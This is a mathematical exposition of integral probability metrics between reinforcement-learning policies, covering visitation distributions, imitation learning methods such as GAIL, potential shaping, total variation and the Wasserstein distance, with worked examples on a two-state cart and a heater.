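# Integral probability metrics between policies: how a class of reward functions defines a distance

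## Policies, rewards and visitation distributions

An integral probability metric between policies measures how differently two policies, or decision rules, behave. It is the largest gap between their average rewards over a chosen class of reward functions. Formally, the distance is between two probability distributions, one for each policy, over the situations the policy leads to and the actions it takes in them. These distances came into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, mainly through the study of imitation. There, a learner copies an expert whose reward function is unknown, so it makes sense to ask how badly the copy could do under any reward that seems plausible.

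A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition rule P(s′|s,a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A reward function r assigns a number r(s,a) to every state-action pair. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. If a policy always picks the same action in a given state, these probabilities are all 0 or 1.

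The total reward of a process that never ends can be infinite. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) explains that the usual remedy is to multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that the total stays finite. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) calls the effective planning horizon. This horizon is five steps at γ = 0.8 and a hundred at γ = 0.99.

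### The share of time spent on each state-action pair

Suppose an agent follows π from the start. The visitation distribution ν_π gives the share of time it spends on each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less:

ν_π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1−γ cancels the sum of the weights, so the shares add up to one. If the process stops after each step with probability 1−γ, then ν_π(s,a) is the probability that (s,a) is the last state-action pair before it stops.

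Some work drops the discount and uses the long-run average instead:

ν_π(s,a) = lim (1/T) Σ_{t<T} Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), as T grows without limit

In *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) take this approach. They assume that the chain of state-action pairs is recurrent and aperiodic, which means roughly that it keeps returning to every pair and does not do so with a fixed period. Under that assumption, the starting state has no effect in the long run. It still matters in the discounted form, where the first step alone has a weight of 1−γ.

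The visitation distribution also appears in the literature as the "occupancy measure", often without the factor 1−γ. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) defines it as the expected discounted number of visits, which sums to 1/(1−γ). Leaving out the factor only rescales distances, multiplying them by 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

The expected reward J(π; r) is the discounted sum of rewards multiplied by 1−γ, the convention of Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*. Writing out the expectation and then swapping the order of the sums gives

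J(π; r) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s,a)

= Σ_{s,a} ν_π(s,a) r(s,a)

Expected reward is therefore the average of r under ν_π, so it depends on the policy only through its visitation distribution. The same holds for the long-run average reward with the long-run ν_π. For two policies π₁ and π₂ with visitation distributions ν₁ and ν₂, the difference in expected reward is Σ_{s,a} [ν₁(s,a) − ν₂(s,a)] r(s,a) for any r. A reward function on state-action pairs can give the policies different expected rewards only if ν₁ and ν₂ differ at some pair, in which case a reward of 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere does so. Comparing policies by expected reward therefore means comparing their visitation distributions, and the only remaining choice is which reward functions to allow.

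### A process with two states

A cart is always at one of two stations, L or R, and starts at L. Its two actions are "stay", which leaves it where it is, and "cross", which moves it to the other station. The discount factor is γ = 0.8. Policy π₁ crosses from L with probability 1/2 and from R with probability 1/4. Policy π₂ crosses from L with probability 1/4 and from R with probability 1/2.

To find ν₁, start with the share of time d(L) that the cart spends at L under π₁. This share has two sources: the start, with weight 1−γ = 0.2, and arrivals from the step before, with weight 0.8. The cart is at L after a step if it was at L and stayed or was at R and crossed, so

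d(L) = 0.2 + 0.8 [½ d(L) + ¼ (1 − d(L))]

which gives d(L) = 0.5. (With one such equation for each state, these are what Syed and colleagues call the Bellman flow constraints, here rescaled to sum to one.) Multiplying by the action probabilities splits each station's share between the two actions. The same steps for π₂ give d(L) = 0.75. In the long-run average, the start drops out and crossings from L must balance crossings from R, so π₁ spends one third of its time at L.

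| State-action pair | ν₁, γ = 0.8 | ν₂, γ = 0.8 | ν₁, long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 1/6 |
| L, cross | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 1/6 |
| R, stay | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1/2 |
| R, cross | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1/6 |

With a reward of 1 for staying at R and 0 for everything else, π₁ has an expected reward of 0.375, or a discounted sum of 0.375/0.2 = 1.875, and π₂ has an expected reward of 0.125. For an arbitrary reward function, the advantage of π₁ over π₂ is

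−0.3125 r(L, stay) + 0.0625 r(L, cross) + 0.25 r(R, stay)

The pair (R, cross) drops out of this expression because both policies visit it equally often. When at R, π₂ is twice as likely as π₁ to cross, but it is at R half as often. A reward that depends only on crossings from R therefore has the same expected value under both policies.

### Getting the policy back

Given ν_π, one can usually read off the policy by dividing the share of each pair by the total share of its state:

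π(a|s) = ν_π(s,a) / Σ_{a′} ν_π(s,a′)

For π₁ at station R this is 0.125/(0.375 + 0.125) = 1/4, as expected. Syed and colleagues proved that every set of shares satisfying the flow constraints belongs to a policy of this form, and later work on imitation relies heavily on this result. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, cite it for the one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures.

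The visitation distribution ν_π determines π(a|s) only in states that the policy reaches. In other states, the formula for π(a|s) gives 0/0. For example, if a cart always stays at L, its visitation distribution puts all its weight on (L, stay), whether the policy at R is to stay, to cross or to toss a coin. Guo and Laurière therefore let the policy be arbitrary in states with no weight. The correspondence between policies and visitation distributions is one-to-one when every state has some weight, for instance because the process may start anywhere. The ambiguity in unvisited states doesn't affect expected reward as long as the starting distribution and the transition rule stay the same. But if the cart later starts at R, its behavior depends on the part of the policy that ν_π doesn't determine.

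The division also assumes that the policy depends only on the current state. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that when γ is below 1, any policy that uses memory has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state. Their smallest example has one state and two actions, loop and end the episode. A policy that loops exactly n times and then ends the episode has the same discounted visits as one that ends it at each step with a suitable fixed probability, even though only the second policy's episodes vary in length.

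### Imitation learning

In imitation learning, a learner tries to reproduce an expert's behaviour on a task using only demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions. The learner does not see the reward.

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning on the recordings to predict the expert's action in each state. But a small mistake takes the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples and is likely to make a larger mistake. The older alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. This avoids the build-up of errors, but many versions must solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward.

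Syed and colleagues worked on apprenticeship learning, a variant that Abbeel and Ng had introduced in 2004. The true reward is an unknown weighted mixture of a few known functions; for driving, these might depend on the car's speed and the position of other cars. The goal is for the learner to do at least as well as the expert under the true mixture. The mixture could put all its weight on any one function, so the learner trains against the worst case, which is the function on which it compares least favourably with the expert.

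Ho and Ermon generalised this by adding a penalty on the cost function to inverse reinforcement learning, where a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. They showed that finding a cost and then training a policy on it is equivalent to choosing the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's, with a bonus for randomness in its actions. The penalty determines how closeness is measured. With no penalty, the learner must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly, which is impractical when a finite set of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs unseen. A penalty that rules out every cost outside a small class gives apprenticeship learning.

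Their own choice of penalty led to generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. The method borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. GAIL alternates between two updates:

1. Run the current policy, collect its state-action pairs, and adjust a classifier D, the discriminator, so that D(s,a) is high on the learner's pairs and low on the expert's.
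2. Treat log D(s,a) as a cost and take a reinforcement learning step that lowers it, which moves the learner towards pairs that the classifier attributes to the expert.

The discriminator thus acts as a reward function that changes as the learner does, to expose the remaining gap between the learner and the expert. It does not estimate the expert's reward. According to Xu and colleagues, the optimal D for a state-action pair is the learner's visitation probability divided by the sum of the learner's and the expert's. When the two distributions match, D is 1/2 everywhere, and a constant reward contains no information about what the expert wanted.

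Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid walk, behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tested. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task, where it needed fewer demonstrations. Although GAIL generally needed few demonstrations, it required about as much interaction with the environment as training the experts from the true reward had.

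The name "GAIL" causes confusion because it refers to two different objectives. The original GAIL trains its discriminator as a classifier with a logarithmic loss, so it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is not an integral probability metric. Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the name for a version without the logarithms. In that version, the learner minimises the difference in expected reward between the expert and itself, maximised over reward functions in a class R. They call this maximum the R-distance.

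Researchers have since applied the adversarial scheme to language models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a method in which a discriminator separates expert responses from the model's own, using features that the practitioner picks. The reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's score, and each state-action pair consists of a prompt and a whole response.

### Comparing visits and comparing actions

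Behavioural cloning and GAIL differ in what they compare as well as in how they train. Cloning measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from the expert's in each state the expert visits. GAIL compares visitation distributions, which depend on both the policy and the transition rule. A learner can be close to the expert by either measure and far from it by the other.

In one version of the cart example, γ = 0.99 and the expert always stays at its current station. The learner does the same, except that it crosses from L to R with probability 0.01. Their action probabilities differ by 0.01 at L and are identical at R. But the learner never leaves R, so it spends about half of its discounted time there, while the expert spends none. In the long-run average, the learner spends all of its time at R.

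There is a limit to how far this can go. Total variation (TV) is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) bounds the TV between the learner's and the expert's distributions over states by γ/(1−γ) times the TV between their action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits. The proof collects the state-to-state transition probabilities under each policy into a matrix, P_L for the learner and P_E for the expert. The two state distributions d_L and d_E then satisfy

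d_L − d_E = γ (I − γP_L)⁻¹ (P_L − P_E) d_E

where I is the identity matrix. The difference P_L − P_E is one step's worth of disagreement, and the inverse matrix, which adds up its consequences over all later steps, can magnify it by at most 1/(1−γ). For the cart the bound comes to 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 and the true figure is about 0.50, so the bound is loose by a factor of only two. Xu and colleagues trace the poor worst-case guarantee of cloning to this kind of accumulation.

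Conversely, two policies can disagree completely at one state and still have similar visitation distributions. With γ back at 0.8, suppose both policies cross from L once in a thousand steps, but at R one always stays and the other always crosses. The TV between their visitation distributions is only about 0.004, because both policies are rarely at R. Whether 0.004 is a small difference depends on how much reward can be at stake at R, and so on which reward functions the comparison allows.

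## How a class of reward functions defines a distance between policies

Let R be any set of reward functions on state-action pairs. The R-distance between two policies π and π′ is then

d_R(π, π′) = sup_{r∈R} [J(π; r) − J(π′; r)]

= sup_{r∈R} Σ_{s,a} [ν_π(s,a) − ν_π′(s,a)] r(s,a)

Here "sup" denotes the supremum, the smallest number that none of these differences exceeds. A reward in R whose difference equals the supremum is called a witness reward. With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum.

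For the cart policies π₁ and π₂ at γ = 0.8, the difference in expected reward is −0.3125 r(L, stay) + 0.0625 r(L, cross) + 0.25 r(R, stay). Maximising this expression over different classes of reward functions gives very different distances.

| Rewards in the class | Distance between π₁ and π₂ | A witness reward |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0 | Any constant |
| Between 0 and 1, depending only on the action | 0.0625 | 1 for crossing, 0 for staying |
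| Between 0 and 1, depending only on the station | 0.25 | 1 at station R, 0 at station L |
| All rewards between 0 and 1 | 0.3125 | 1 for (L, cross) and (R, stay), 0 otherwise |
| All rewards between 0 and 10 | 3.125 | 10 for (L, cross) and (R, stay), 0 otherwise |
| All rewards, without any bound | Infinite | None |

In the third row, for instance, the distance depends only on the share of time each policy spends at station R, which is half for π₁ and a quarter for π₂. Every row compares the same two policies, so a distance such as 0.25 means little unless one knows which reward functions are in the class.

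### From probability theory to imitation learning

Probability theorists studied distances of this form long before anyone applied them to policies. Zolotarev's 1983 survey, *Probability metrics*, called them metrics with a ζ-structure. The current name comes from Müller's 1997 paper, *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*. Many models in applied probability are too complex to solve exactly, so people replace a distribution with a simpler one and need to know how much error this causes. Most of the quantities they care about are averages of some function, so a natural measure is the largest error in the average over a set of such functions.

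Müller gives an example from insurance. A stop-loss contract pays the part of a loss that exceeds a threshold. The stop-loss metric between two loss distributions is the largest difference in expected payment over all thresholds. The function class is the set of contracts an insurer might write, much as R is the set of rewards an agent might face.

For some time, these distances were used mostly to prove theorems, such as central limit theorems. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) set out to make them practical in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*. Among other results, they showed that an integral probability metric is the negative of the lowest risk, or expected loss, achievable by a classifier whose decision function must come from the given class. A discriminator in adversarial training is such a classifier.

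The link to adversarial training became explicit with Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. They wanted one formula for the various objectives that people used to train generative adversarial networks. Let μ be the distribution of real data, ν the distribution of generated data, F a class of discriminators with outputs between 0 and 1, and m a concave "measuring function". Their distance is

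sup_{D∈F} E_μ[m(D(x))] + E_ν[m(1 − D(x))] − 2m(½)

If m is the logarithm and F is all functions into [0,1], the result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to scale. If m(t) = t, the constants cancel, leaving E_μ[D(x)] − E_ν[D(x)], which is an integral probability metric. Arora and colleagues named this the neural net distance for the case where F is a set of neural networks of limited size.

*Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) uses an integral probability metric for a learner that sees the expert's observations but not its actions. The learner works forward through time, and at each step it picks a policy that brings the distribution of its next observation close to the expert's. The functions in the metric's function class represent future costs rather than immediate rewards. The paper's guarantee requires this class to contain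 the expert's value function, which gives the expected future cost from each observation.

Chen and colleagues then applied the approach of Arora and colleagues to policies. They replaced real and generated data with the long-run visitation distributions of two policies, and discriminators with reward functions. The Wasserstein distance uses all functions whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between those points. Arora and colleagues had written that when this distance is small, one can safely conclude that the two distributions are almost the same, whereas the neural net distance can be small even when the distributions are not very close. Chen and colleagues make the same contrast for policies, and they apply the warning about small networks to reward classes based on kernels as well.

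### Symmetry, the triangle inequality and zero distances

Swapping the two policies changes the sign of J(π; r) − J(π′; r), and so does replacing r with −r. Chen and colleagues require R to contain −r whenever it contains r. The supremum is then the same in both directions, so d_R(π, π′) = d_R(π′, π). The distance also can't be negative, because r and −r give opposite differences, at least one of which is zero or more.

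The triangle inequality holds even without the condition on signs. For a third policy π″,

J(π; r) − J(π′; r) = [J(π; r) − J(π″; r)] + [J(π″; r) − J(π′; r)]

For every r in R, the first bracket is at most d_R(π, π″) and the second is at most d_R(π″, π′), so the left-hand side is at most d_R(π, π″) + d_R(π″, π′). This bound does not depend on r, so it also holds for the supremum over R, which is d_R(π, π′).

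A metric must also be positive between any two different things. The R-distance is often only a pseudometric, meaning that it can be zero between two different policies. Suppose the class R contains only rewards for crossing from station R. Both cart policies spend a share of 0.125 on that state-action pair, so the distance between them is zero, although they behave differently at both stations. Müller notes that an integral probability metric is a true metric on probability distributions exactly when its class separates them, meaning that for any two different distributions, some function in the class has a different average under each. Even with such a class, the distance is zero between policies that differ only in states neither of them reaches, because their visitation distributions are the same.

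### Different classes with the same distance

Adding rewards to R can raise the distance but never lower it, because the supremum then covers more cases. Multiplying every reward in R by a positive number c multiplies the distance by c. Some additions to R have no effect at all. A constant added to a reward raises the expected reward of both policies equally and cancels in the difference. Mixtures add nothing either. Suppose r = w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Then

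J(π; r) − J(π′; r) = Σ_i w_i [J(π; r_i) − J(π′; r_i)]

The difference between two policies' expected returns under a mixture of r₁, …, r_k is the weighted average of their differences under each r_i. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so some single r_i separates the policies at least as well as the mixture does. Apprenticeship learning relies on this fact. If R also contains the negatives of r₁, …, r_k, the same argument covers every combination whose weights have absolute values summing to at most one.

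Müller called the largest class of functions that gives a certain distance its maximal generator. It consists of every function made from the original class by mixing, changing signs, adding constants and taking limits in a suitable sense, and it can be far larger than the original class. For example, the Kolmogorov metric is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions on the real line, and defining it requires only the functions that jump from 0 to 1 at some threshold. Müller proved that its maximal generator contains every function on the line whose rises and falls add up to at most 1, so two distributions that are close on all the step functions are equally close on all of these.

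### Potential shaping

Policies that act in the same process have a further invariance, which probability distributions in general lack. Potential shaping is a way of adding hints to a reward, for instance to encourage a learner to move towards a goal, without changing which policies are best. It uses a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replaces r with

r_Φ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

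where the expectation is over the next state s′ after action a in state s. To see what this does to expected reward, add up the extra terms along the process with their discount weights:

Σ_t γ^t (γ E[Φ(s_{t+1})] − E[Φ(s_t)]) = −E[Φ(s_0)]

The positive part of each term cancels the negative part of the next, and only the first negative part survives. (This requires Φ to be bounded, so that γ^t E[Φ(s_t)] shrinks to zero.) Multiplying by 1−γ gives

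J(π; r_Φ) = J(π; r) − (1−γ) E[Φ(s_0)]

The last term depends on the starting distribution but not on the policy, so it cancels when we subtract the expected rewards of two policies with the same starting distribution and transition rule. Adding a different shaping term to each reward in R therefore does not change the distance. A constant potential c adds (γ−1)c to the reward, so for γ below 1, invariance to adding a constant is a special case. For the long-run average reward, the shaping term is E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). Its average over T steps is (E[Φ(s_T)] − E[Φ(s_0)])/T, which goes to zero as T grows.

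On the cart, shaping can remove every reward for staying. Set Φ(L) = 5r(L, stay) and Φ(R) = 5r(R, stay). With γ = 0.8, the shaped reward for staying is then zero at both stations, and the shaped rewards for crossing are

r_Φ(L, cross) = r(L, cross) + 4r(R, stay) − 5r(L, stay)

r_Φ(R, cross) = r(R, cross) + 4r(L, stay) − 5r(R, stay)

Policies π₁ and π₂ cross from station R equally often, and their shares for crossing from L differ by 0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625. Multiplying the first line by 0.0625 gives the earlier expression for the difference in expected reward. So under any reward function, the difference in expected reward between these two policies is due entirely to how often they cross from L.

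The same calculation shows that Müller's condition for a true metric is stronger than policies need. A class that separates all distributions on the cart's four state-action pairs must contain at least three reward functions, because such a distribution has three free numbers. For visitation distributions, two reward functions and their negatives are enough. One gives a reward of 1 for crossing from L, and the other gives a reward of 1 for crossing from R. If two policies agree on both, they agree on every shaped reward and therefore on every reward.

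Shaping does not change the distance, but it can move a reward into or out of a class. A reward of 1 for staying at station R has the same expected value under any policy as a reward of 4 for crossing to R and −5 for crossing back. A class of rewards between 0 and 1 contains the first but not the second, which spans nine units and so would not fit even after adding a constant. A bound for the class still applies to both. More generally, an R-distance bounds the difference in expected reward for every reward function that some potential can bring into the class R, however large the function's original values are.

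### When only one direction matters

Zhang and colleagues define the R-distance by the same formula but do not require R to be closed under sign change. The result is a one-sided comparison that can be negative, so, as they note, it is not a metric in general.

Suppose the class R contains just two rewards for the cart, one that gives 1 for staying at station R and one that gives 1 for crossing from L. Policy π₁ gets more reward than π₂ on both, by 0.25 and 0.0625 respectively. So d_R(π₁, π₂) = 0.25, but d_R(π₂, π₁) = max(−0.25, −0.0625) = −0.0625. If π₂ is the expert and π₁ the learner, this negative value means that the learner outperforms the expert by at least 0.0625 on each reward in the class. In general, d_R(π, π′) ≤ 0 means that π′ does at least as well as π on every reward in R.

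The one-sided distance suits a learner that aims to perform well, because it doesn't penalise outdoing the expert. Adding the negatives of the two rewards makes the distance 0.25 in both directions, and it is then zero only if the learner earns exactly what the expert earns on each reward. Müller and Arora et al. get the same effect by taking the absolute value of the difference in their definitions. Which version to use depends on what R represents. If R lists the rewards the expert might be pursuing, the one-sided version fits better, because a reward and its negative are seldom both plausible. The symmetric version is better for detecting any difference in behaviour, since the sign of the difference doesn't matter then.

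### Constant rewards and all bounded rewards

A class made up only of constants gives a distance of zero between any two policies. At the other end is the class of all rewards between 0 and 1. This class doesn't contain −r when it contains r, but it does contain 1−r, which differs from −r only by a constant, so the distance is symmetric. The best choice of reward is easy to find: pay 1 on the pairs that π visits more than π′ and 0 on the rest. The resulting difference in expected reward is

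Σ_{s,a} max(0, ν_π(s,a) − ν_π′(s,a)) = ½ Σ_{s,a} |ν_π(s,a) − ν_π′(s,a)|

When the class contains every reward function with values between 0 and 1, the distance is total variation (TV), because a reward that takes only the values 0 and 1 marks an event, and its expected value is the probability of that event. For the two cart policies, TV is 0.3125. Müller and Sriperumbudur et al. use functions between −1 and 1, which doubles the distance, so their total variation runs from 0 to 2.

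TV limits what any class of bounded rewards can show. Suppose the highest and lowest values of each reward in R are at most B apart. Subtracting the lowest value and dividing by B puts the reward between 0 and 1, so the rules for constants and scaling give

d_R(π, π′) ≤ B · TV(ν_π, ν_π′)

Two policies with a TV of 0.004, like the pair that disagree only at the rarely visited station R, can therefore differ in expected reward by at most 0.004 if rewards range over one unit, and by at most 4 if they range over a thousand. With no bound on the rewards, as Sriperumbudur and colleagues point out, the distance is infinite unless the two distributions are identical, which makes it useless in practice.

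The link between TV and rewards can also be used in reverse, to turn a statistical distance into a game. *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) studies imitation in very large populations of players, but it also considers the single-agent case, where it sums the absolute differences between the expert's and the learner's state-action distributions at each time step. This sum equals the largest difference in total reward over all rewards between −1 and 1, where the reward may change from one step to the next. Minimising the sum is therefore a contest between a learner that chooses a policy and an opponent that chooses a reward, as in GAIL.

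### The contrast with f-divergences

The Jensen–Shannon divergence in the original GAIL belongs to another large family, the f-divergences (or φ-divergences). Each comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(ν, ν′) = Σ_{s,a} ν′(s,a) f(ν(s,a)/ν′(s,a))

An f-divergence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities at each pair. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, is the f-divergence with f(t) = t log t. An integral probability metric instead depends on the difference between the two probabilities, weighted by a reward.

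Sriperumbudur and colleagues compare the families by writing an f-divergence as a supremum too:

D_f(ν, ν′) = sup_g E_ν[g] − E_ν′[f\*(g)]

where g ranges over all real-valued functions and f\* is the convex conjugate of f, a second convex function that one computes from the first. Here the class of functions is always the same, and the choice of f determines the divergence. For an integral probability metric, the second term is simply E_ν′[g], and the choice of class determines the distance.

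Up to scale, TV is the only non-trivial distance that is both an integral probability metric and an f-divergence. The proof by Sriperumbudur and colleagues starts from the fact that every integral probability metric is a pseudometric. Most f-divergences aren't. On the cart, for example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.281 from π₁ to π₂ and about 0.265 in the other direction, so it isn't symmetric. An f-divergence satisfies both symmetry and the triangle inequality only if the graph of f consists of two straight lines that meet at t = 1. If their slopes are α below 1 and β above it, the divergence equals (β−α) times TV. If the slopes are equal, the divergence is zero for every pair of distributions, which is the distance for constant rewards.

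The practical difference is greatest when two policies have no state-action pairs in common. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence is then log 2 and their Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, however similar the pairs are. By either measure, a driver who always turns the wheel by 10 degrees is as far from one who turns it by 10.1 degrees as from one who turns it by 90. TV is also the same in both cases, at 1. A smaller class of rewards can give a shorter distance in the first case, because it may allow only a small difference in reward between 10 degrees and 10.1.

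### Two policies that never agree

The circle example tests the claim that a small Wasserstein distance implies nearly identical policies, using policies that are as different as possible. The states are the points of a circle of circumference 1, numbered from 0 up to 1, and there are two actions, 0 and 1. The starting state is drawn uniformly from the circle, and so is each later state, regardless of earlier states and actions. Every policy therefore has the same uniform distribution over states, for any discount factor and in the long-run average.

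On a circle split into 2n arcs of length 1/(2n), policy A_n alternates between actions 1 and 0 from one arc to the next, starting with action 1. Policy B_n takes the opposite action in every state. A₁ takes action 1 on the first half of the circle and action 0 on the second. With n = 500, both policies switch actions every thousandth of the circle.

Let q_n(s) be +1 where A_n takes action 1 and −1 where it takes action 0. At each state one policy collects r(s,1) and the other r(s,0), so

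J(A_n; r) − J(B_n; r) = ∫ q_n(s) [r(s,1) − r(s,0)] ds

A reward that depends only on the state has no effect on the integral. Neither does one that depends only on the action, because each policy takes each action half of the time. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the integral is at most 1. It reaches 1 when r is 1 for the action that A_n takes and 0 for the other. TV between A_n and B_n is therefore at its maximum of 1 for every n.

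However, the witness reward has to change with n. The witness for n = 1 assigns a reward of 1 to action 1 on the first half of the circle and to action 0 on the second half. For larger n, the difference between A_n and B_n under this reward is 1/n when n is odd, because all but one of the arcs in each half cancel in pairs. When n is even, all the arcs cancel and the difference is zero.

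## 1-Lipschitz rewards and the Wasserstein distance

At n = 500, the reward that fully separates A_n from B_n switches between 0 and 1 every thousandth of the circle. Few tasks have rewards like that. For example, a driver's reward for keeping a safe gap to the car in front should hardly change with an extra centimetre. The Wasserstein distance, written W1, comes from a class of rewards whose steepness is limited.

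Stating the limit requires a ground metric, which is a chosen distance d(x, y) between individual state-action pairs x and y. A reward r is 1-Lipschitz if

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y

and W1 is the R-distance for the class of all 1-Lipschitz rewards. The class restricts the slope of a reward but not its size, so pairs that are far apart may have very different rewards. If no two pairs are more than D apart, each reward ranges over at most D units, and the earlier bound for bounded rewards gives W1 ≤ D · TV.

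W1 depends on the ground metric, so doubling every ground distance doubles W1. Researchers choose this metric in different ways. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, for example, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure distances in a learned space that reflects how states lead to one another. An extreme choice is to set the distance between any two different pairs to 1. A reward is then 1-Lipschitz exactly when its values span at most one unit, so W1 equals TV, as *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) also notes.

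In *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xiao, Ziesche et al. (2019) based an imitation method on 1-Lipschitz rewards. Rewards in many tasks are rare and arrive late, and Xiao et al. argue that a smooth reward is easier for a learner to optimise. In their robotic experiments, the method achieved a higher average reward than the baselines and needed only one expert demonstration.

### Moving one distribution onto another

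W1 also has a definition that does not mention rewards. Think of ν_π as a pile of earth spread over the state-action pairs, and of ν_π′ as the shape the pile should have. Moving an amount w from x to y costs w · d(x, y). A transport plan M says how much weight M(x, y) goes from each x to each y. The amounts leaving x must add up to ν_π(x), and the amounts arriving at y must add up to ν_π′(y). Weight that stays put counts as moving from x to x, at no cost. (Probabilists call such a plan a coupling.) The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem equates the best reward with the cheapest plan:

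sup_{r 1-Lipschitz} [J(π; r) − J(π′; r)] = min_M Σ_{x,y} M(x, y) d(x, y)

W1 is therefore also called the earth mover's distance. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives the theorem for separable metric spaces, which include the circle and every finite set.

A small example shows why the two sides agree. A heater has one state and three actions, which set it to 18, 19 or 21 degrees. Because there is only one state, the visitation distribution is the list of action probabilities. The ground distance between two actions is the difference in degrees.

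| Setting | Share under π | Share under π′ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 degrees | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 19 degrees | 0.7 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| 21 degrees | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The obvious plan is to move half of the 0.6 surplus at 19 degrees to 18 and half to 21. The probability moved times the distance, summed over both moves, is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9. One 1-Lipschitz reward is minus the distance in degrees from 19, which is −1, 0 and −2 at 18, 19 and 21. The expected reward is −0.4 under π and −1.3 under π′, so the difference is also 0.9.

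To see that neither can be improved, take any plan M and any 1-Lipschitz reward r. Because the amounts leaving x total ν_π(x) and those arriving at y total ν_π′(y),

Σ M(x, y) d(x, y) − [J(π; r) − J(π′; r)] = Σ M(x, y) [d(x, y) − (r(x) − r(y))]

No bracket on the right is negative, so the average distance that any plan moves weight is at least the difference in expected reward between the two policies, for every 1-Lipschitz reward. The right-hand side is positive only when the plan moves weight along a route where the reward falls by less than the distance. It is zero for the plan above, because the reward falls by 1 over one degree and by 2 over two degrees.

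A less efficient plan moves 0.2 from 18 to 21, 0.5 from 19 to 18 and 0.1 from 19 to 21. It also turns π into π′, but its total weight times distance is 1.3 instead of 0.9. Between 18 and 21, the reward falls by only 1 over a distance of 3. Multiplying the difference of 2 by the 0.2 moved along that route gives the extra 0.4.

The harder half of the theorem is that some reward always leaves the cheapest plan with no waste. Such a reward would have to fall by the full distance along every route in use. Suppose the plan uses the routes x₁ → y₁ and x₂ → y₂. The reward must also be 1-Lipschitz between x₁ and y₂ and between x₂ and y₁. Adding up these requirements gives

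d(x₁, y₁) + d(x₂, y₂) ≤ d(x₁, y₂) + d(x₂, y₁)

This inequality means that swapping the two destinations would not reduce the total distance. The longer plan fails this test. It sends weight from 18 to 21 and from 19 to 18, a total distance of 4, whereas a swap would leave the weight at 18 in place and send the other from 19 to 21, a distance of 2. Swapping 0.2 units in this way turns the longer plan into the shorter one. A plan that minimizes the total distance passes the test for every pair of routes and for every longer cycle of swaps. One can prove that a suitable reward exists for any plan that passes all these tests.

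In transport theory, this reward is known as a Kantorovich potential, and Xiao and colleagues' method uses it as the reward to learn from. The theorem also helps in calculating W1. Any plan gives an upper bound on W1 and any 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound, so if the two bounds agree, both the plan and the function are optimal (*Functional Analysis*, 2021).

### The remark of Chen and colleagues

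Chen and colleagues conclude that the two policies are "nearly the same almost everywhere" when W1 is small. Their sentence closely follows one by Arora and colleagues but makes a stronger claim. Arora and colleagues called only the distributions "almost the same", and they were writing about the Jensen–Shannon divergence as well as W1.

The original sentence is right even on a strict reading for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each distribution to the midpoint between them. Gibbs and Su list the inequality 2 · TV² ≤ KL, and the TV from either distribution to the midpoint is half the TV between the two distributions. So the square of the TV between them is at most twice their Jensen–Shannon divergence. When this divergence is small, the two distributions give every event nearly the same probability.

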